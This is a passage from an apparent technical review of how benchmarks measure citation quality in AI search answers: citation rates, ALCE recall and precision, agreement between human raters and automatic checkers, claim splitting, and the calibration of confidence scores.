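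GPT-4o's 2% probably makes it look better than it is. Its log seems to list only the pages it cited, and the researchers saw far more page visits when they tried OpenAI's search in the ordinary chat interface. If the log leaves out searches that led to no citation, then the answers counted as having searched are nearly the same as the answers that cited something, and a citation rate near 100% is almost guaranteed. The figure for all answers doesn't have this problem, although the researchers' rule against links missing from the log affects it a little.

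People quote both 30% and 92% from this study as the share of answers without citations. The first figure pools all the answers, and the second covers only Gemini's. The pooled figure depends on how many answers came from each provider. Sonar, which usually cites something, supplied 45% of them, and Gemini only 17%. With equal weight for the three providers, the share without citations would be 42%. The version published in the journal *Data & Policy*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), has the same headline figures as the working paper.

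The study doesn't report how often answers with checkable claims lacked citations. That share would probably be somewhat lower than the share for all answers, because someone who asks for a poem or a few lines of code may not need a source. Answers about games and creative writing had no citation in 40% of cases, and those about software engineering in 33%. But topic can't explain most of the gap between systems. Strauss and colleagues found that the system mattered more than the topic, and the share of Gemini answers without citations, 92%, is far too high to be explained by requests that don't need a source.

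If a benchmark aims to show whether readers can check what they are told, the best denominator for its citation rate is all answers with checkable claims, whether or not the system searched. A research agent's run that ends without a cited report should also count as uncited. The citation rate for only those answers where the system searched is useful for diagnosis, provided that the logs are complete.

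### Pages read but not cited

Strauss and colleagues were mainly interested in the pages that a system reads and does not credit, because publishers lose visitors and income when this happens. The typical (median) Sonar answer drew on 10 pages and cited 5. The typical Gemini answer drew on 4 and cited none, and GPT-4o's log listed 2 pages, both cited. (The abstract puts Sonar's citations at three to four pages, which is lower than the median of 5 in the paper's own table.)

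The systems faced different questions and read different numbers of pages, so the researchers also compared them using a statistical model that adjusts for these differences. It first estimates the chance that an answer leaves any page uncited, then the number of uncited pages in answers that do. For a question about current affairs, with five search results and an answer of typical length, it predicts 3.12 uncited pages for Sonar, 3.04 for Gemini and 0.18 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure again probably reflects its selective log.

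A system may open five pages that contain the same information, and one good link is then enough for a reader to check the claim. The researchers, however, assumed that every page in a log was relevant. A benchmark of how well readers can verify answers should not require a citation for every page read.

The study also compared systems that had answered the same question. For each extra page opened, the number of extra citations ranged from about 0.19 for Sonar Pro with a larger search setting to 0.44–0.45 for the versions of Sonar with a reasoning step. Differences between versions from one provider were much larger than those between providers. A citation rate for "Perplexity" or "OpenAI" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact version and settings.

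All eleven systems are long out of date. Newer models can cite nearly everything when instructed to. In the clinical study, from September 2026, 11 of 14 models cited more than 90% of their claims, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%. These figures show what the models can do under such instructions, not what people see in everyday search. The average link counts that Rao and colleagues found in 2026 for ordinary models with search suggest that answers with no links have become less common, but an average doesn't show how many answers still have none.

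### One citation where two are needed

An answer can count as cited and still leave out much of its evidence. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CiteControl, a benchmark that tests whether models cite all the documents an answer depends on. Its opening example asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A reader needs two documents to check the date, because one says that Kinshasa is the capital and the other reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004.

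Each question in CiteControl comes with about 20 documents, and the researchers know in advance which ones contain the evidence, so they can score citations without a checker. They score only the questions that a model answered correctly, since no document could support a wrong answer. They ignore citations beyond a set number so that a model gains nothing by citing everything.

All but the smallest models almost always cited the necessary document when a question needed only one, but every model did worse when the evidence was spread over several. The table below shows the average share of the necessary documents that each model cited. The first two columns cover question sets that need one document, and the last two cover sets that usually need several.

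| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |

On the harder questions, models sometimes cited the wrong documents and tended to cite too few. They usually cited the document that contained the answer, such as the report of the coup, but missed the one needed for the earlier step, such as the document that names the capital. Oddly, most models did better when no single document stated the answer, such as on questions where they had to work out the time between two events. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document that states the answer outright leads models to cite less of the other evidence.

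Research agents can also lose citations when several models work on one report and each passes its notes to the next. Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences in the reports of three such agents to the step that introduced the fault. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, the model that assembles the text. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, in which it relied on uncited notes, left out the citation or gave only some of the sources needed. A reader who sees an uncited sentence therefore can't tell whether the statement was invented or its source was dropped. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% by instructing the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it original extracts from the sources instead of another model's notes.

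## How is it judged whether a source supports a claim?

At first, people judged whether sources supported claims, and researchers still test automatic checkers against human labels. But trained people disagree with one another, so those labels are an imperfect standard.

### Human raters

Rashkin and colleagues worked with nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad. Five of them judged each text, first on whether they could understand it without the source and then on whether the source supported it.

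The paper's support rates cover only the answers that raters could understand. Raters understood 43.0% of the answers from a small version of the language model T5 with no training for the task, and found support for 82.6% of those. After training, they understood 99.0% and found support for 87.9% of those. The share of all answers that were both understood and supported rose much more than the support rate, from about 36% to 87%.

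The guidelines borrow a test from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American radio network. Raters imagine they wrote the source and decide whether they would accept the text as an accurate account of it. The test measures fidelity to the source, not the quality of the writing. In one set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, raters judged that the source supported 15.6% of the replies written by people and 92.4% of those from a model trained to stick to its source.

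Across four datasets, two raters gave the same verdict on support 88 to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for the Wikipedia conversations. Two of the paper's authors also judged 50 texts from each of two tasks, and their agreement with the raters was lower (0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers to questions). The authors were usually stricter, especially when the wording was vague. For instance, the raters accepted an answer's claim that John Mayer had created a charity, but the authors did not, as the matching sentence in the source passage named only "mayer".

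The raters were much less reliable at judging whether a summary was understandable. They agreed only moderately with one another (0.46) and no better than chance with the authors (−0.04).

If trained raters using the same guidelines disagree on one text in ten, a checker that agrees with one of them 90% of the time performs about as well as a person.

### Entailment models and the ALCE formulas

Many automatic checkers are entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models. Researchers train them on pairs of texts to predict whether the first text, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone who accepts the first should also accept the second. Many of these models can also predict that the premise contradicts the hypothesis, or that it does neither. In a citation benchmark, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis.

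*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark and the best-known formulas for scoring citations this way. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and allows it up to three citations, each to a 100-word passage. Its checker, an entailment model called TRUE, receives the statement without the rest of the answer. ALCE therefore skips the raters' first stage, and TRUE may lack the context to resolve a pronoun such as "he".

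Let $\phi(P, s)$ be 1 if the checker finds that the text $P$ entails the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. Statement $s_i$ cites a set of passages $C_i$. Its citation recall is 1 if it cites anything at all and the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

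Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation $c_{ij}$ is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining citations are sufficient without it:

$$\phi(c_{ij}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{ij}\}), s_i) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average recall of its statements, and its precision is the average precision of its citations.

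Suppose an answer says "George Harrison was born in 1943 and released his first solo album in 1968" and cites three pages. Page A gives his date of birth, page B gives the album's release date, and page C describes the film *Wonderwall* but gives neither date.

| Citation | Supports the statement alone? | Are the other two sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | No | No | Counts |
| Page B | No | No | Counts |
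| Page C | No | Yes | Irrelevant |

The three pages together support the statement, so its recall is 1. Two of the three citations count, so precision is 67%. If the answer had dated the album to 1967, recall and the precision of all three citations would be 0, even for the page that correctly gives Harrison's date of birth.

The rule allows some redundant citations. If two biographies each give both dates, both count, because each supports the statement alone. Gao and colleagues intended this, since human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

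But the rule goes wrong when two pages support the same part of a statement. Suppose page C also gives the album's release date. Pages A and C are now sufficient without B, and A and B without C, so B and C both count as irrelevant. Precision falls to 33%, although page C has become more useful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and describe a rule from an earlier human study that avoids it. Under that rule, a citation that partially supports the statement counts if all the citations together support it fully and none does so alone. In 2023 they knew of no model that could recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

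The flaw shows up when ALCE's judgements are compared with those of human raters. The two matched on 85.1% of judgements for recall but only 77.6% for precision. The raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

Automatic and human scores were much closer when averaged over a whole system. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% according to ALCE and 74.7% according to people. The gap widened when the researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. ALCE's figure rose by 8.6 points and the human figure by 4.6, so nearly half of ALCE's gain came from choosing answers that the checker overrated. On a second set of questions, human ratings confirmed most of the gain.

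### Other meanings of recall and precision

Later benchmarks use the same names for different formulas. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of Chinese web search summaries, calls ALCE's recall the "AIS score" and defines "citation recall" differently. The checker first finds the set of supplied documents that fully or partially support a sentence. Recall is the share of this set that the answer cited, and precision is the share of cited documents that are in this set. A system can therefore lose recall by not citing a supporting document that the reader doesn't need.

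*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of questions about images, scores full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Recall is the score a sentence's citations get together, and precision is the average of the scores each citation gets alone.

The table shows how the statement about Harrison scores under all three schemes. It assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, that the system could choose from pages A, B and C, and that page C gives neither date. Each cell shows recall, then precision.

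| Pages cited | ALCE | WebCiteS | MAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% |
| A, B and C | 100%, 67% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 33% |
| A only | 0%, 0% | 50%, 100% | 50%, 50% |

Suppose pages A and B each support half of a statement. Citing both is the best the system can do, but its precision under the MAVIS formula is only 50%, because neither page is sufficient alone. If the system cites only A, half of the statement is unsupported, and recall is 0% or 50% depending on the benchmark. A passing share requires full support, so it should follow ALCE's definition of recall.

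### Hard cases

Automatic checkers often miss small details. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) examined 321 wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5 in *AttributionBench*, a test of such checkers. They attributed 66% of the errors to overlooked details, such as dates, numbers and names, or to a failure to draw a simple inference. In one case, GPT-3.5 accepted a source describing a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor.

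A claim with the right name and the wrong date is difficult to judge because nearly all of its words match the source. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words easily mislead checkers. In one example, an answer about a video game's soundtrack has a citation that only names the game's designer. Checkers often accepted the citation because the game's title appeared in both.

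A single word can determine whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way to approximate a mathematical function, is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook page is relevant but contradicts the claim, because it defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

Checkers may wrongly reject a claim when confirming it requires a calculation. One claim in AttributionBench is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The source extract mentions a possible appearance in 2026 and puts Ireland's last one "24 years earlier". Human annotators labelled the claim as supported, but GPT-3.5 labelled it as unsupported. Li and colleagues list this as a problem with the human label, because they think the extract can't establish the year. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002,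 so the annotators were right if "the finals" in the extract means the World Cup finals.

Other inferences need background knowledge. Hu and colleagues describe a claim that England last reached the World Cup quarter-finals in 1990, with a source that reports a semi-final in 1990 and fourth place in 2018. The source contradicts the claim, but seeing this requires knowing that a team must play in the quarter-finals to finish fourth.

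Some checkers have more trouble than others with claims that need several sources. Hu and colleagues' CAQA benchmark sorts claims into four types: those with a single source, those that combine independent facts, those that combine facts about a shared person or thing, and those that depend on a chain of facts. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had a micro-F1 score (here, the share of correct labels) of 0.745 on single-source claims, 0.559 on independent facts, 0.473 on facts with something in common and 0.492 on chains. Hu and colleagues conclude that checkers usually do worse on complex claims, but in their results the drop is large mainly for the GPT models. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.589 and 0.638 on all four types.

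A missing hedge is harder to judge, even for people. Suppose a source reports that a drug may prevent headaches, and the answer says that it prevents them. The answer fails under the guidelines of Rashkin and colleagues, which count misleading wording and slight changes of meaning against a text, but many readers would accept it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three language models with human annotators. Of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that one annotator considered supported. The researchers attributed this to the model's stricter use of the category "overstated" in borderline cases. A benchmark can reduce such disagreements by stating in its guidelines whether "may prevent" supports "prevents".

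When cited sources conflict, the verdict depends on how the checker combines them. Suppose one page puts an album's release in 1968 and another in 1969. A claim that it came out in 1968 passes under a rule that requires only one supporting source, such as SourceCheckup's, but fails in WebCiteS, where a sentence must not contradict any of its citations. ALCE joins the pages into one text and has no rule for conflicts, so the result depends on how the entailment model handles the contradiction. The WebCiteS rule fits the "according to" test best, because a reader of both pages couldn't say that, according to them, the album came out in 1968. The two pages together would fully support an answer that reported both dates, but a checker that compared it with each page separately could miss this.

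### Whole sentences or smaller claims?

Many sentences contain several facts. A checker can judge the whole sentence at once, as ALCE does, or a language model can first split it into smaller claims for separate checks. If the sources support three of a sentence's four facts, the sentence fails under the first method and scores 75% under the second.

Checkers that evaluate whole sentences tend to accept a claim when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error when a claim with several parts is not split up. These checkers can also wrongly reject a citation that supports only one part, because an ordinary entailment model cannot recognize partial support.

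Deng and colleagues dealt with the second problem by training a model to split sentences. Splitting raised the share of human annotators' citations that their checker found from 74.5% to 82.3%, while its precision stayed at 77.7%. The checker agreed reasonably well with the annotators on whether a sentence should cite a given document, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.648 in a set-up that also predicted which sentences needed a citation.

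However, splitting a sentence into smaller claims can lose information. For about 8% of sentences, the claims together did not entail the original. If the missing part is the unsupported one, the sentence may wrongly pass. Deng and colleagues pass a sentence if its citations support either the whole sentence or all of its parts, so splitting can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the connection between them. "The minister resigned because of the report" might become "the minister resigned" and "there was a report", and a source could support both without linking them. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries because two accurate passages can give a false account when combined, for instance if they put events in the wrong order.

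Splitting also doesn't help with some claims that need two sources. "George Harrison was born in 1943 and released his first solo album in 1968" can be split into one claim for each page. But "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" can't be split this way, because it doesn't include the birth and release dates that a reader needs to check it.

Even when a sentence splits cleanly into smaller claims, the checker needs the right evidence for each one. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on several fact-checking datasets. On one of them, splitting claims raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) by about 0.06 when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. It made almost no difference when every smaller claim came with the evidence for the whole. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence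 lowered the score by about 0.07.

How finely to split an answer into claims seems to depend on the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that fine splitting improved entailment models' results in a 2023 study, and that later research found the best claim size differs between checkers. One of the later studies, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), trained a system to adjust the size of claims until a given checker was most confident. This may improve accuracy, but a benchmark that did it would split the same answer differently for each checker, so its claim counts would not be comparable across checkers.

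Splitting also requires several checks per sentence. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* tested both approaches and used whole sentences for the rest of the study, mainly to avoid the extra checks.

A checker can still accept too many small claims. Hu and colleagues took 200 partially supported answers and divided them into facts. People found support for 58% of the facts, GPT-4 for 84%, and GPT-3.5 for 93%. Three models that the researchers had trained on CAQA accepted too few, only 18 or 19%.

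When measuring the share of claims that pass, it makes sense to judge each claim as a whole and split it into smaller claims to find which part failed. A benchmark that splits sentences should use the same splits for every checker and have people review a sample of the splits for missing parts.

### How well do automatic checkers match people?

AttributionBench combined seven earlier datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score about 50%. Its scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The best-known result is that GPT-3.5, after training on the task, reached only around 80%, with 77.7% on datasets similar to its training data and 81.9% on others. GPT-4, without special training, scored 73.3% and 78.9% on the same two groups. A much smaller trained model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 84.2% on the unfamiliar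 datasets, higher than both. On questions written by experts in various fields, no checker scored above 62%.

Telling GPT-3.5 to be stricter and check every detail helped little. The main effect was that the model wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more. Showing it the question as well as the claim didn't help either, partly because it then rejected claims that the source supported but that didn't answer the question.

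About 27% of the model errors that Li and colleagues examined arose because the human annotators had read the whole web page, while the model got only the extract the annotators had copied from it. A fair test has to give annotators and models the same text.

All of these models are long out of date, and so are most of those in CAQA, which tested 25 checkers a year later. A program generated CAQA's about 161,000 examples from a database of facts. To create a partially supported claim, for example, it removed a necessary fact before ChatGPT wrote the source text. In one case, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, and the source lists him among the film's stars but doesn't mention Patrick.

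Without training on CAQA, every checker had trouble with partially supported claims and often marked them as fully supported. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score for partial support of 0.456, or 0.520 with a few examples in its prompt. Models trained on CAQA scored above 0.9 overall but did much worse on real answers. Vicuna 13B, an open model, scored 0.933 on CAQA after training and only 0.38 on 215 human-labelled answers from ALCE. It had probably learned more about how CAQA's examples are generated than about how to judge support.

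Hu and colleagues also labelled 300 of the generated examples by hand. The checkers' overall scores were nearly the same with either set of labels (a correlation of 0.97), so the generated labels are good enough to rank checkers, though individual labels may still be wrong. In one example labelled "contradictory", the answer says that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, and the source says that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie*. These could be two different works, in which case the source is irrelevant.

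Studies from 2026 often report better agreement, at least on ordinary examples. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 pairs, each containing a clinical claim and a quote, as full support, partial support or neither. The two annotators agreed with each other on 91.4% of the pairs. The study's checker, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with one of them on 91.4% and with the other on 88.6%. In all 14 disagreements, the checker was stricter than the annotator, so the study's figures for full support may be slightly too low.

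Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, to sort citation failures by five criteria. They compared its labels with the majority label of three annotators on 200 examples per criterion. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.79 and 0.88. In the audit of multimodal search, the three models agreed with one annotator on 80 to 90% of claims. Two annotators both labelled 49 of those claims and agreed on 88% of them.

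Leung and colleagues got lower figures on a harder test. They planted errors and misleading citations in a long report on 25 topics and tested eight language models on its 624 pairs of claims and sources. The source supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs. The models' F1 scores for recognizing support ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, and kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. A checker that accepted every pair would have had an F1 score of about 0.31. The margins of error of all eight models overlapped, so the test doesn't establish that any of them judges support better than the others.

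The labels in that study also depend partly on language models. Six models judged every pair, and one human reviewer confirmed or corrected the results. The reviewer settled 115 disputes about support, and the six models matched those decisions only 43 to 67% of the time. Two of the eight models in the final test, including Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six, which could have helped them. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't explain their findings on cost and quality, because one of the two models is cheap and the other is expensive. They add that the disputed cases allow a separate comparison, since a person settled them.

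A checker that is accurate on its own test may be less accurate on other material. *AtomCite* (2026) presents a system that checks citations to pages in long documents. With the cheaper models from three companies, it was right about 93% of the time on 928 synthetic examples. On an outside text benchmark that the researchers hadn't tuned it for, its accuracy was 77.0%, even though they counted partial support as a pass.

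Ambiguous labels make comparisons between checkers even less certain. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 14 fact-checking benchmarks in which such labels substantially changed the ranking of the models.

A benchmark should test its checker on a sample of the answers it scores, with at least two people labeling each one. The sample should include some answers with partial support and some that need two sources. If the two people agree on 88% of the sample and the checker agrees with each of them on 87%, it would be hard to tell whether another checker was better. If the checker agrees with them on only 75%, its mistakes could change the benchmark's result considerably. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested five checkers that ranged from lenient to strict. Using a stricter or more lenient checker can change the reported rate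 even when the answers stay the same.

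## Where does the confidence number come from, and can it be trusted?

A benchmark needs a score for every citation to apply a threshold. At least five different numbers are called confidence, and some of them are unrelated to whether a source supports a claim. For example, a model can be almost certain, and correct, that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, but still link to a page that mentions neither his age nor the album.

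### Five kinds of confidence

| Kind | Where the number comes from | Does it concern the citation? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of support | A checker compares the claim with the source | Yes |
| Stated confidence | The answering model writes down how sure it is | Only if someone asks it about the citation |
| Likelihood | The answering model's probabilities for the words it wrote | No |
| Reward score | A model trained on human ratings scores the answer | Only if people rated the support |
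| Agreement | The share of repeated answers or judgements that match | Only if a checker repeats its judgement of the citation |

The passing share depends on the checker's probability of support. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on fact-checking models, describes how one entailment model built on T5 produces this number. The model reads a claim and a document, then writes "1" if the document supports the claim and "0" if it doesn't. Before writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the probability of "1".

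A general language model can produce a score in the same way, but the score may carry little information. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined models that judged whether texts were relevant to a search. In yes-or-no judgements, every model averaged above 95% confidence, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Any chatbot will give a confidence percentage if asked, but research on the quality of these numbers is mixed. Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026), in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, cite one study in which stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities for its answer, and another in which they were too high and clustered near the top of the scale. Models also give higher ratings when an answer appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of the four options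 in multiple-choice questions. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 135 to 243%, depending on the method, when the user appeared to have given the answer, and 198 to 315% when the model itself appeared to have given it. A benchmark therefore shouldn't use the answering model to rate its own citations.

The likelihood of an answer measures how predictable its wording was to the model. *AB-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from retrieved passages, uses the average probability of the answer's $N$ tokens as one of its signals:

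$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\text{token}_i)$$

Likelihood can be high for a widely repeated mistake and low for a correct answer that can be phrased in many ways. The formula doesn't include the cited source.

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and gives each answer a score, which developers use to train other models. In the usual method, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and equals $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these predictions, so a reward of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% probability. Unless the raters judged only how well the sources supported the text, the score also reflects other qualities they cared about, such as a clear style.

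Agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the most common result. If a model answers the Harrison question ten times and gives 25 in eight of them, agreement is 0.8, regardless of which pages it links to. If a checker judges the same citation ten times and accepts it eight times, agreement is also 0.8, but here it is about the citation. It still measures only consistency, so a checker that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.

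### Gemini's discontinued citation scores

Gemini 2.0 and earlier models returned a confidence score for each reference in their answers. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, a reference page for developers, defines the score as a number between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the reference supports the claim. For Gemini 2.5 and later, the list of scores is empty, and Google tells developers to ignore it.

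The interface still shows which sources belong to which part of an answer, so an outside benchmark can collect the citations, but it needs its own checker to score them. One candidate is Google's separate grounding-check service, which has a default threshold of 0.6. A benchmark that compares several companies would need a common checker anyway, because Google's scores for its own citations are little help in predicting how another company's citations would score.

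Google's definition also established only that a higher score meant more confidence. It did not imply that nine in ten citations scored 0.9 would support their claims.

### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if supported citations tend to score higher than unsupported ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose someone picks one supported and one unsupported citation at random, with scores $s^+$ and $s^-$. AUROC is the chance that the supported one scores higher, with ties counting half:

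$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Of the citations that score about 0.8, about 80% should have support. To measure this, researchers sort citations into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that people judged to be supported. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of citations in each bin:

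$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share supported}_m - \text{average score}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations, $M$ is the number of bins, and $n_m$ is the number of citations in bin $m$. Suppose a checker scores 200 citations and people then label them:

| Score | Citations | Average score | Share supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 0.20 | 35% | 0.15 |
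| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 or above | 100 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.20 |

The ECE is (40 × 0.15 + 20 × 0 + 40 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.15, but the error is larger for citations that pass a threshold of 0.9. Half of the citations pass, with an average score of 0.95, but a quarter of those that pass have no support. A benchmark should therefore publish the whole table, or at least the row above its threshold.

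Real checkers have similar gaps. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested Jev, a checker that returns a probability of support without writing any text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.099 with ten bins and 0.107 with fifteen, so the result depends slightly on the number of bins. Jev's low scores were too low, since 29% of the claims it scored at about 0.05 had support. Its scores were too high in a narrow band near the top, and it was wrong about ten claims that it had rated as certain.

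A checker can rank citations well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 60 supported citations scores between 0.96 and 0.99, and 40 unsupported ones scores between 0.91 and 0.94. Every supported citation outranks every unsupported one, so AUROC is 1. But all 100 score above 0.9, so a benchmark with that threshold would report a 100% pass rate when only 60% have support. A threshold of 0.95 would separate the two groups, but finding that threshold requires labels.

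Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect AUROC. If the same checker reported the square of each score, the unsupported citations would score between 0.83 and 0.88 and fail the 0.9 threshold, while the supported ones would score between 0.92 and 0.98 and still pass. The share that passes would drop from 100% to 60%, even though the checker would be no better at telling supported citations from unsupported ones.

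Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. In the table above, 129 of the 200 citations have support. A checker that gave every citation a score of 0.645 would have an ECE of 0, because that score matches the share with support, but an AUROC of 0.5, because it couldn't distinguish supported citations from unsupported ones.

### When a checker uses only a few scores

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well language models and other tools detect bad references in scientific papers. Its benchmark has 2,526 entries, some real and some with faults such as an invented title, the wrong authors or a conference that doesn't exist. It tests whether a reference's details are right, not whether the publication supports a claim. But the tools return a confidence with each verdict, so the results still bear on whether such numbers can be trusted.

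Kim and colleagues used the stored confidences of eight models on 1,119 entries to find the threshold that gave each model the best F1 score for detecting bad references. They compared each threshold with the default of 0.5.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.927 | 0.041 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.903 | 0.052 | 0.890 | 0.892 |
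| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.202 | 0.783 | 0.786 |
| Mistral Large | 0.744 | 0.229 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.741 | 0.238 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.739 | 0.265 | 0.631 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.695 | 0.279 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.609 | 0.316 | 0.727 | 0.727 |

For seven of the eight models, the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points. Kim and colleagues explain that the models use too few distinct confidence values for a threshold to separate much. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 8.2 points, but only by wrongly flagging 34% of the real references instead of 10%.

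Some of the confidence scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a median confidence of 0.95 both when they were right and when they were wrong. DeepSeek's F1 of 0.727 was only slightly better than flagging every entry, which would have scored about 0.70 because more than half of the entries were bad. Calibration also depended on the prompt. In a smaller test with four versions of the instructions, GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.145 to 0.233.

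The passing share may change a lot even when F1 changes little. When scores cluster on a few values, the share stays flat between those values as the threshold rises, then drops suddenly when the threshold passes one of them. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up more than 78% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 in 42% of replies. With confidences like these, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 would cut the passing share by 42 percentage points, while raising it from 0.91 to 0.94 might change almost nothing.

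Some scores are default values that software fills in when it can't read a model's reply. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, the software recorded 0.5 for these replies, which made up 46 of 320 cases for one model and 44 for another. A citation benchmark that passes any score of 0.5 or more would count each of them as a supported citation. It would be better to count them as failures and report their number.

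### Confidence from checked claims

A benchmark can measure confidence by checking the claims in an answer instead of asking the model how sure it is. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models and 528 questions about chemistry and materials. A program extracted claims such as molecular formulas and checked them against scientific databases and physical laws. The share of checked claims that passed had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 when used to predict whether the model's claims were correct, compared with 0.139 for the model's stated confidence. Asking the models to state their confidence within the answer instead of afterwards made them more confident but no better calibrated.

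This share is the same kind of fraction that the set-fraction rule compares with φ. The result suggests that it is a better guide to an answer's reliability than the model's own assessment, although the checks tested whether claims were true, not whether a cited source supported them. An answer with a single checkable claim can only score 0 or 1, and the program missed claims in unfamiliar formats, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's chemical formulas, which used special subscript characters.

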